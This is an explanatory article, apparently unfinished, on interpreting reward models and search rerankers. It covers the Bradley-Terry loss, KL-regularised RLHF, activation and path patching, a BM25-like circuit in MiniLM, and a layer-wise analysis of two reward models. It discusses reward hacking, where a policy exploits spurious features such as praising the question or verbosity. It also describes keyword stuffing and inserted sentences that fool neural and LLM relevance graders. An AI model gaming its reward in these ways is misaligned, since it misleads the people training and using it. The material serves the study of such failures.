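# How to interpret reward models and other models that output a score

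## How a scoring model turns text into one number

A scoring model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a single number. Search engines use scoring models called rerankers to order candidate pages by relevance to a query. Spam filters and moderation systems use text classifiers, which return the probability that a text belongs to some category. Reward models rate a language model's response to a prompt and are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and another language model, the policy, is trained to produce responses that score well. Interpreting a scoring model means finding out which properties of a text affect the number, and how.

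### The shared design

Engineers usually build all of these models in the same way. They start from a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that has already learned from a large body of text. The transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, the hidden state, at each one. The engineers take the final hidden state h at one chosen token and attach a linear layer, the head, which turns it into a number:

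score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. In a reward model, w is the reward direction.

The search version dates from *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019). It joined a query and a passage into one input for BERT, a transformer from Google, and fed the output vector for the input's opening marker into a single layer to score the passage. A model that reads the query and document together is called a cross-encoder. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so a faster word-matching method first picks about a thousand candidates. On MS MARCO, a test built from real users' queries, the reranker scored 35.8 on a measure that rewards putting a relevant passage near the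 top, compared with 28.1 for the best earlier system.

Reward models usually take h from the last token of the response, because in most current language models only the last token has access to all the others. *CRISP* (2026) uses the formula above, with no upper or lower limit on the score, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts the same kind of linear layer on a model with 72 billion parameters. Rerankers often use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) to turn the score into a probability, as *CoRT* (2020) does. The sigmoid always increases with z, so it doesn't change the ranking.

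Some reward models don't have a single w, so methods that depend on one need adapting. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) has a small nonlinear network as its head. ArmoRM, an open reward model examined in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt.

Search rankers and reward models differ in their training data and in the pressure on their scores. Nogueira and Cho trained their ranker on single passages labelled relevant or non-relevant, while reward models train on comparisons. Web authors who want a higher search score rewrite a page, wait, and see where it ranks. A policy in training gets a score for every response it produces, and each update shifts it towards whatever scored higher. As a result, a scoring flaw that a few web authors would find over a year can come to dominate a policy's responses within one training run.

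### Why only differences count

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs in the data. If both responses score the same, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred one leads by 2 points, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

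Scores of 3 and 1 give this result, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any function of the prompt alone to the score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. One could add 100 to all scores for one prompt and subtract 7 from all scores for another without changing the loss on any comparison. The preference data don't determine these constants, so developers sometimes fix them for convenience. *ToolRM* (2025) adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted each of its reward models so that the starting policy's outputs scored zero on average.

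An explanation of a reward model's score therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt. There is no good account of why a single answer scored 4.2, because the number includes an arbitrary constant, b. But we can ask why it scored 1.5 points more than another answer, since subtracting the scores cancels b and everything the two hidden states share, leaving w·(h₁ − h₂). Cross-encoders trained on single labels are different because their loss ties a raw score of zero to a probability of one half. Even with these models, though, a search engine uses only the order of the documents for one query.

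### Looking inside

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. If an early layer adds a vector that records the presence of a bulleted list, that vector stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

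A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. "The response contains a bulleted list" is one example. A feature is spurious if it changes the score without making the response better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives verbosity, politeness and formatting as typical cases, which correlate with high ratings but don't cause success at the task. Nothing in the activations marks a feature as spurious. Identifying one requires a judgement about quality, because the same bulleted list that helps in a recipe is out of place in a letter of condolence.

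The simplest test of what affects a score compares a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled property, and needs no access to the model's internals. For example, if the inputs are the same answer with and without a closing compliment, the difference between their scores is the effect of the compliment in that context. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, made a coarser controlled change to the input of a BERT cross-encoder. When they masked every word of each passage that did not occur in the query, ranking quality fell from 69.3 to 31.7 on a 100-point scale. When they masked the query words and kept the rest, it fell only to 49.9. The model therefore seems to rely more on the context around the matching words than on the matches themselves. But they did not retrain the model on masked text, and a passage reduced to a few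 words among blanks is unlike its training data, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Any edit that produces unnatural text has this problem.

A probe looks for a property in the activations. A researcher might collect hidden states from 500 confident and 500 hedging answers and fit a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier works on new answers, the model represents confidence at that layer. Nadaf's software extracts directions of this kind and measures how closely each one lines up with w. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the score depends on it. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a large dictionary of features, look for properties nobody has named in advance.)

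A reward head is nearly a probe. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the whole reward model is a linear head on a middle layer of a frozen network, and the choice of training comparisons determines the head's direction.

### Attribution and activation patching

Attribution splits a score into the amounts that each component or feature adds to it, without changing the model's computation. The residual stream is a sum and the head is linear, so the score is also a sum if the final normalisation step is held fixed. Each layer's contribution is the dot product of w and what that layer added to the residual stream. If an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of one response and 0.5 to the score of another, it accounts for 1.5 points of the gap. Nadaf calculates these contributions layer by layer.

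Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations to test how they affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. With a scoring model, the researcher measures the change in the score.

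Attribution and patching can disagree. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the score, and a later layer picks up the same signal and subtracts 0.8. Attribution assigns 1.0 to the attention layer. Patching out the attention layer's signal also removes the later layer's subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.2. Patching can also show a large effect where attribution shows none, because a component that writes nothing along w gets an attribution of zero even if a later component that contributes a great deal depends on it entirely. Attribution describes how the score was produced on this run, so finding out what would happen if something changed requires patching.

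In patching, copying activations from the altered input into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, the first test finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda also report backup components that take over when the usual one fails, in one case compensating for about 70 per cent of the loss. A patch traces only what differs between its two inputs, so a pair of responses with identical formatting can't show how a model scores formatting.

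Nadaf points out that preference pairs are convenient for studying reward models because each pair already contrasts a better response with a worse one. These are seldom minimal pairs, since real answers usually differ in length, tone, content and correctness all at once. Patching between them can therefore locate where the score gap arises without identifying which property caused it.

Attribution patching is a fast linear approximation of activation patching. Despite the word "attribution" in its name, it belongs with patching because it estimates the effect of an intervention. *For What Reason?* (2026) uses it alongside ordinary patching.

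### What optimisation does to a score

RLHF rewards a high score and charges the policy for moving away from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the language model it started from, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model rarely gave. Its unit is the nat. The weight β is the price of each nat.

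Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and this would be true of a perfect reward model too. With it, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In Korbak and colleagues' reading this is a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels against Z(x), so here too only differences matter.

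A small β means a weak restraint. Some papers use the inverse of this β and write exp(β·r), so that a large β means a weak restraint. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) both do this. In what follows, a small β always means a weak restraint.

We can use the formula to predict how a reward model's scoring will affect the trained model's responses. Suppose 1 per cent of the starting model's responses open by praising the question, and this praise adds 0.5 to a score that is otherwise the same for every response. With β = 1, the optimal policy praises the question 1.6 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, each response that opens with praise becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others, and the share rises to 60 per cent. Actual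 training only approximates this optimum.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes for a reward model's score without any training. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers long gave its KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n gets. The formula is nearly right when each individual response is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large. It gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-n does for a comparable effect, so KL divergence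 is a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimize.

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Some authors use the term only when quality falls. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues studied the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then declined, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a higher score still raises quality, though by less than the score rises. A decline therefore requires something else, such as heavier-tailed noise or a systematic error that selection can amplify.

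Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find how far optimisation remains useful. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget in nats. Optimising past about log M nats should therefore bring no further gain and may do harm. When they varied M from 600 to 300,000, √log M fitted the peak gold score well, though for their smallest reward model plain log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M). On either curve, the peak score rises very slowly as M increases.

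### Three questions to ask of any scoring model

The first step is to find which features drive the score. Minimal pairs and patching give direct evidence because they change something and measure the result, while probes and attribution mostly identify candidates. The next step is to determine which of those features are spurious. This requires an outside standard of quality, such as human judges or a gold model, because examining the model's internals is not enough.

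The formula for the optimum suggests that we can predict which features a policy will exploit from each feature's effect on the score, its starting frequency and β. But those effects are measured on ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation drives a policy into regions that the reward model's training data covered thinly, where superficial traits can dominate the score. The size of a scoring error also doesn't fully predict the damage it does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the familiar case, in which a bad output outscores the best one, and a less obvious case, in which a bad output gets a middling score that is higher than the policy's current average, and the policy stalls near it. A list of spurious features is therefore a set of predictions, and testing them requires optimising a policy against the reward model and examining its outputs.

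## A search reranker that computes a version of BM25

BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores a document for a query by counting the query's words in it. Search engines still use it, often to pick the candidates that a neural reranker then sorts. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced how one small reranker, a cross-encoder, produces its score in *Pathway to Relevance*. They found that it computes something much like BM25 but also gives credit for words with related meanings. The study first appeared in February 2025 as *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*.

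### The formula

BM25 adds up one number for each word t of the query q:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · TF(t, d)·(k₁ + 1) / [TF(t, d) + k₁·(1 − b + b·|d|/avgdl)]

TF(t, d), the term frequency, is the number of times the word t occurs in document d. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. Its simplest form is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t. |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The constant k₁ sets the saturation, which is how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b sets the penalty for long documents.

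Suppose someone searches a million pages for "Quebec weather", and 1,000 of the pages contain "Quebec" and 50,000 contain "weather". Using natural logarithms, the IDFs of the two words are 6.9 and 3.0. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, four pages score as follows.

| Page | "Quebec" | "weather" | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | average | 9.9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | twice the average | 7.0 |
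| C | 0 | 5 | average | 5.3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | average | 10.9 |

Page C gets 5.3 points for five mentions of "weather", not 15. More mentions could never raise that above 6.6, which is less than page A gets for mentioning "Quebec" once. Page D ranks first without mentioning the weather. Keyword stuffing, the old trick of repeating search terms on a page to raise its ranking, exploits this weakness.

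### Minimal pairs from retrieval axioms

Researchers in information retrieval have listed axioms that a sensible scoring function should satisfy. One axiom, from a 2004 paper by Fang, Tao and Zhai, is that a document with more occurrences of a query word should score higher. Lu and colleagues used the axioms to design minimal pairs. They started with 10,000 pairs of a web query and a document and edited each document in several ways.

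| Axiom | Part of BM25 | Edit to a document about Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| More query words, higher score | term frequency | append "Quebec" |
| Related words also raise the score | none | append "Toronto" |
| Each repetition adds less | saturation (k₁) | replace "It" with "Quebec" in one sentence after another |
| Irrelevant text lowers the score | length (b) | append one to five unrelated sentences |

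To choose the related word, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose 20 candidates and kept the one whose embedding was closest to the query word's. The two words can be only loosely related, as with "Quebec" and "Toronto". A page about Toronto is little use to someone asking about Quebec. Word rarity has its own axiom, which they studied separately by examining the model's word vectors.

Earlier researchers tested rerankers against the axioms one at a time. In 2020, Câmara and Hauff found that BERT doesn't satisfy most of them. Lu and colleagues think this is because the model combines several considerations, so no single axiom holds on its own.

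### Path patching

The reranker is ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, or MiniLM for short. It has 33 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the input, which add up to one, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. Head 10.1 is head 1 of layer 10, counting from zero. As in other BERT rerankers, the score comes from the final vector at the marker at the start of the input.

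Ordinary activation patching shows how much a head matters to the score but not which later components pass its signal on. Path patching tests one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver, in four runs:

1. Run the model on the original document and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the edited document and save those too.
3. Run it on the original document, giving the sender its activation from the edited one. Hold every other component at its original value, let only the receiver recompute, and save the result.
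4. Run it on the original document once more with the receiver's saved value in place, and measure how far the score moves towards the edited document's score.

Lu and colleagues began with the score as the receiver and found the heads that directly affect it. They then made those heads the receivers and worked back to the input, using 2,000 random pairs.

### The circuit

Thirteen matching heads, spread over layers 0 to 8, compare words. In these heads, a query token puts most of its attention weight on copies of itself and a little on related tokens. The correlation between attention and the similarity of the two tokens' embeddings averages 0.50 in the matching heads and 0.13 in the others. The total weight that a query token puts on the document therefore works as a soft term frequency. Path patching traced the input to these heads directly to the embeddings, with little contribution from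 other layers, so the comparison seems to begin in the matching heads.

To check that the heads matter, Lu and colleagues replaced their outputs with average values, a test called mean ablation. The average score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an extra related word fell from −2.0 to −4.6. They don't report what happens when they ablate thirteen other heads, so some of the drop may be general damage. Both sets are edits of the same base documents, so the seven-point gap between their scores before ablation suggests that repeating a query word raises the score far more than adding a related word.

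The evidence on saturation and length is weaker. As "Quebec" replaced "It" in successive sentences, attention to the word jumped at the first occurrence and then levelled off in most of the matching heads. Saturation would produce this pattern, but some levelling off is inevitable because a token's attention weights can't add up to more than one. The paper is inconsistent about length. In the main text, attention falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but in the appendix it rises even as the score falls. If attention does rise, some other component must apply the length penalty, and Lu and colleagues did not find one.

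Two query contextualization heads, 8.10 and 9.11, then move the results between the query's tokens. In both heads, all the query's tokens attend mainly to its one or two rarest words, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. In the query "Where is Wellesley", the tokens "where" and "is" would receive the signal that "Wellesley" has a match. BM25 has no such step because it scores each word independently.

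In four relevance scoring heads, 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, the opening marker attends to the query tokens and receives the evidence of document matches they hold. Three of the heads focus on rare query words, while 10.10 focuses on common ones. In the February version, Lu and colleagues report correlations between attention and IDF of 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.80 for 10.7, 0.78 for 10.4 and only 0.21 for 10.10. Patching identified the same four heads for repeated words and for related words, so both kinds of match affect the score through the same heads.

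This division depends on information about which words are rare, and that doesn't seem to come from the matching heads, whose output barely correlates with rarity (0.14). Lu and colleagues found it in the embedding matrix W, the table that holds a starting vector for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler ones, with the largest first:

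W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + …

Each u is a list with one number per token, each v is a direction in the embedding space, and σ gives the size of the term. The numbers in the leading list, u₀, have a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' IDF, so rarer tokens tend to have lower numbers.

If the model uses this number as a measure of rarity, changing it should change how much the word counts. For a query such as "computer science department number", Lu and colleagues wrote two nonsense documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science". They scaled the number for "computer" by factors of up to 40. Scaling it to mark the word as rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and in head 10.1 the opening marker's attention shifted towards "computer". Scaling it to mark the word as more common had the opposite effect, apart from small reversals at some scales.

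This is good evidence that the number matters, but the edit changes more than rarity. It also alters the vector for "computer" in both the query and the document, and the matching heads compare those vectors, so stronger matching could explain part of the rise.

### Rebuilding the score from its parts

A model can contain all the parts of BM25 and still compute its score some other way. Lu and colleagues tested this by trying to rebuild the score. While MiniLM processed a query and a document, they recorded each query token's total attention to the document in each of the thirteen matching heads, and looked up its entry in u₀. A linear regression then predicted MiniLM's score from three quantities, added up over the query's tokens:

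−u₀(t), M(t, d) and −u₀(t)·M(t, d)

M is a weighted sum of the thirteen attention totals, and the last quantity corresponds to IDF times TF. The weights were fitted on 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest.

For queries of up to five tokens from MiniLM's training collection, the rebuilt score had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's actual score, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with tuned constants. The larger test used 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 other collections, divided into 19 groups by query length. Its results include NDCG@10, which measures ranking quality and is 1 when the best documents fill the top ten places in the right order.

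| | Rebuilt score | BM25 | Random features | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with MiniLM's score (median) | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | – |
| Rank correlation with MiniLM (median) | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 | – |
| NDCG@10 (mean) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.84 means that the rebuilt score accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in MiniLM's score. That is a strong result for a formula with so few components, and few interpretability studies attempt such a test. But the comparison with BM25 favours the rebuilt score. BM25 has two adjustable constants, while the rebuilt score uses a separate regression for each query length, each with its own fitted weights, and takes its inputs from MiniLM's own attention values. A fairer comparison would be with the same regression on thirteen heads from outside the circuit, which Lu and colleagues don't report.

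The test also puts BM25 at a disadvantage by covering only the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query. These all match the query's words fairly well, so BM25 has less to distinguish them by. This selection also leaves out documents that answer the query in different words, where matching by meaning would matter most.

A reranker orders the documents for one query, but the correlation of 0.84 pools pairs from many queries. The rarity term depends on the query alone, so it can help predict which queries get high scores without helping to order any documents. The rank correlation appears to be calculated separately for each query, which makes it more relevant. Its median is 0.76, but its mean is 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so for some queries the rebuilt order differs a lot from the reranker's.

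On NDCG, the least favourable measure, the rebuilt score ranks documents worse than MiniLM does, and plain BM25 beats both. Lu and colleagues describe the result as 88.4 per cent alignment with MiniLM's effectiveness, but random features reach 69 per cent by the same calculation.

Some of what's missing may be in the MLP layers, which Lu and colleagues left out of the analysis. They also suggest that MiniLM draws on world knowledge from its pretraining, and that a linear formula can't capture everything a neural network does. The test also can't show that BM25 is a better match than related formulas. Older formulas such as TF-IDF also multiply word counts by rarity, and the regression has no separate terms for saturation or length that could distinguish BM25 from them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniLM may also implement one of these older formulas.

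The larger BERT cross-encoder that Rau and Kamps studied also ranks documents differently from BM25. Only a third of its top ten documents were also in BM25's top ten. When Rau and Kamps masked everything in each passage except the query's words, it ranked the passages much worse than BM25 does.

### Rerankers built on large language models

MiniLM is very small by current standards, and many newer rerankers are large language models with billions of parameters. Studies of these larger models have found regions and attention heads that matter, but no circuit that could be used to reconstruct a score.

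Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answers a query, without fine-tuning it for the task. They patched activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. Patching had the largest effect at the document's tokens in early layers, at the instruction's tokens in middle layers, and, from about layer 15, at the last token, where the model produces its "yes" or "no". A few heads, such as head 11 of layer 8, link the query to the document much as MiniLM's matching heads do, but patching even the strongest of these restored only about a tenth of the difference between the two runs.

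Liu and colleagues then ablated the 80 heads with the largest effects, out of the model's 1,024. Accuracy on relevance judgements, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.91 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Ablating 80 random heads left it at 0.91. Ablating only the 20 heads chosen at the last token reduced it to 0.55, while ablating the 20 chosen at the query's tokens reduced it only to 0.81. At least one of the last-token heads writes "yes" or "no" directly, so much of the drop may come from damaging the model's ability to answer rather than its ability to compare texts. Liu and colleagues say they can't claim that their components are sufficient for the task.

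Fine-tuning shows what a general language model has to change to become a good ranker. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies RankLLaMA, a reranker made from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its developers trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Perlman and colleagues removed these additions from the attention layers in some parts of the network and kept them in others, without changing the trained MLP layers.

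The base model had an NDCG of 0.20 and the fully trained one 0.91. With attention updates in only six neighbouring layers between 10 and 18, the model recovered more than 0.4 of that gain, although that includes whatever the trained MLP layers contribute on their own. Removing the updates from layers 13 to 18 reduced performance the most. A second version of RankLLaMA, trained on longer documents, showed a similar pattern around layers 7 to 16. The test was easy, since each of the 50 queries had one relevant document among 99 random ones.

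The changes in attention over the same region partly resemble BM25. After fine-tuning, the model attended more to rare words in layers 8 to 19, and its document tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22. Across groups of six neighbouring layers, the increase in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the benefit of keeping the fine-tuning updates in those layers. Attention to identical words fell from layer 11 on, and its correlation with that benefit was only 0.37. The correlation was 0.92 when Perlman and colleagues counted only document tokens attending to the same word in the query. Neighbouring groups share five of their six layers, so these correlations rest on fewer independent measurements than they seem to. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational because they didn't test whether the attention patterns cause the improvement.

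*Hedonic Neurons* (2025) summarises mixed probing results for RankLLaMA. The number of query words found in a document becomes easier to detect in later layers, but the sum of TF times IDF, the simplest BM25-like total, correlates negatively with the model's decisions.

Some engineers now use attention directly to rank documents. *HeadRank* (2026) scores a document by how much the query's tokens attend to the document's tokens in selected heads of a language model, which is nearly the same quantity as MiniLM's soft term frequency. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that the most useful heads can differ between queries. If so, a fixed list of heads, like the thirteen in MiniLM, would be incomplete for a large language model.

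### Keyword stuffing

If this description of the circuit is right, MiniLM should be vulnerable to keyword stuffing, because its matching heads respond to a query word in a document whether or not the document answers the query. Each extra copy of the word should raise the score by less than the one before. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested the same model in *Illusions of Relevance*. They put each query's words at the start of randomly chosen passages and ranked each stuffed passage against 100 passages that BM25 had retrieved for the query. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stuffed passage reached the top five.

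| Inserted text | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query's keywords | 28.0 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Whole query | 36.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |

A random passage with a few query words pasted in outranked nearly all the retrieved passages in more than a quarter of cases, even though the retrieved passages also contained query words. The second insertion helped much more than the third, as expected from saturation. When Tamber and Lin replaced the real passages with lists of scrambled words, those with the keywords inserted once still reached the top five 27.0 per cent of the time.

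The circuit doesn't explain everything they found. The success rate was 28.0 per cent with the keywords at the start of the passage, 4.9 per cent with them in the middle and 7.8 per cent with them at the end. Position plays no part in BM25 or in Lu and colleagues' account of MiniLM. Inserting the whole query also worked better than inserting only its keywords, although the whole query mostly adds words like "what" and "is", to which BM25 gives almost no weight. Most stuffed passages still failed to reach the top five, so MiniLM does more than count matches.

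Three rerankers based on T5, another language model from Google, were also vulnerable. Inserting the keywords three times put 32 to 43 per cent of the random passages in the top five. Large language models that grade passages from 0 to 3 did better. GPT-4o gave stuffed passages a grade of 2 or more in at most 1 per cent of cases. But when Tamber and Lin put an unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave it the top grade 53 per cent of the time. In a search engine, that sentence could be an advertisement or misinformation.

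Resistance to stuffing depends on the model and the prompt. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on passages of 100 random words with the query inserted. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26 per cent of them perfectly relevant, while the newer GPT-4o was far more resistant. Developers train rerankers on grades from language models, and Alaofi and colleagues warn that they may inherit the bias. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

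Knowing the circuit makes one kind of repair possible. Lu and colleagues inserted offensive words into documents and collected 17,537 cases in which this raised MiniLM's score. They then edited the words' entries in u₀ to make them count for less. In 80 per cent of cases, the document with the offensive word then ranked below the clean one, and a heavy edit reduced ranking quality by only 1.4 per cent. This works because the offensive words are known in advance and seldom matter to a search. The same edit can't stop ordinary keyword stuffing, which uses the query's own words, because the reranker also needs those words to find good documents.

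A spurious feature can also pass through the same parts of a model as a useful one. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied models that encode the query and the document separately. These models often score documents about men higher than otherwise identical documents about women. The gender signal starts in the input embeddings and passes through a few late heads that also carry information about word matches. Switching those heads off would probably reduce the gender bias but also make the search worse.

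### What an existing theory contributed

Lu and colleagues got as far as they did largely because BM25 already existed. BM25 gave them a short list of features to look for. They used the axioms to determine how to edit a document to isolate each feature, and whether the edit should raise or lower the score. The formula also specified how the features should combine, so they could rebuild the score and measure what was missing. MiniLM's small size helped too, since testing 144 heads one by one takes little compute.

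Lu and colleagues looked for the parts of BM25 and found most of them, but the theory also narrowed their search. BM25 ignores the position of a word, so they had no reason from the theory to test it. Position turned out to make a large difference to the effect of keyword stuffing.

Reward models have no counterpart to BM25. Researchers can list qualities that might make a response good, such as accuracy, clarity or an appropriate tone, but they have no accepted formula for weighting and combining them. Often they can't say in advance whether an edit should raise or lower the score. For example, a safety warning improves an answer about mixing cleaning products but clutters one about baking bread.

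## Layer-by-layer analysis of two reward models

Even without a formula like BM25 to suggest which features to look for, researchers can study where in the network a reward model's preference arises. In April 2026, Nadaf released reward-lens, a software library for this, and tried it on two open reward models. His main result was that the amount a layer adds to the score did not predict how far the score moved when he replaced that layer's output. The library also has tools for sparse autoencoders and for predicting reward hacking, but he has not yet tested those predictions or run the autoencoders on these models.

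Most interpretability tools were built for language models that generate text. These models multiply their final hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one number for every token in their vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix after earlier layers to estimate roughly which token the model favours at that point. A reward model has only the reward direction w in place of this matrix, so Nadaf uses w wherever the original tools use the unembedding. Each tool then returns one number instead of tens of thousands.

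### The two models

Both models have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork) has the standard linear head. ArmoRM has a more complicated head, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). A linear layer predicts 19 ratings of the response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The gate should give safety a large weight when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small weight when it is a maths problem.

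Most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted some of the verbosity rating from each:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is the sum of the corrected ratings, each multiplied by its weight gᵢ(x) from the gate.

The ratings are linear in the hidden state and the gate never reads the response. For any one prompt x, ArmoRM therefore has an exact reward direction, the same for every response to that prompt:

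w(x) = Σ gᵢ(x)·(wᵢ − λᵢ·w_verbosity)

Nadaf instead uses the plain average of the 19 directions wᵢ, because the gate's weights change from prompt to prompt. This average leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so his layer-by-layer results for ArmoRM describe a different direction from the one the model uses for scoring.

The test pairs come from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of 2,958 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Nadaf used 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. They are far from minimal pairs. For example, in one of the benchmark's easy subsets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred responses and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The verbosity pairs may not test verbosity. Two subsets have exactly 95 pairs, and in one of them the preferred and rejected responses have almost the same average length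 (1,790 and 1,774 characters).

### Splitting the score by layer

Written out in full, the residual stream at the final token after the last layer is

h = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁

Here e is the token's initial vector, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer l. Before the head, both models normalise h by dividing it by its root mean square, S, and multiplying each entry by a fixed number learned in training. If we fold those fixed numbers into w, the score becomes

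score = w·e/S + Σ (w·aₗ/S + w·mₗ/S) + b

This splits the score exactly into 65 contributions and a constant if S is held at its value for that input. But S depends on all 65 parts, so changing one part also rescales the others. Suppose a response scores 10, with b = 0 and S = 1, and one layer contributes 1 point. If removing that layer also lowers S to 0.98, the new score is 9/0.98, or about 9.18, so the score drops by about 0.82 points instead of 1.

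Nadaf's paper is inconsistent about whether the calculation includes S. One appendix describes applying w to vectors without normalising them. Another describes checking that the contributions add up to the model's actual score, which they can do only if S is included. The attribution figures below may therefore be on a different scale from the scores.

### How late the preference appears

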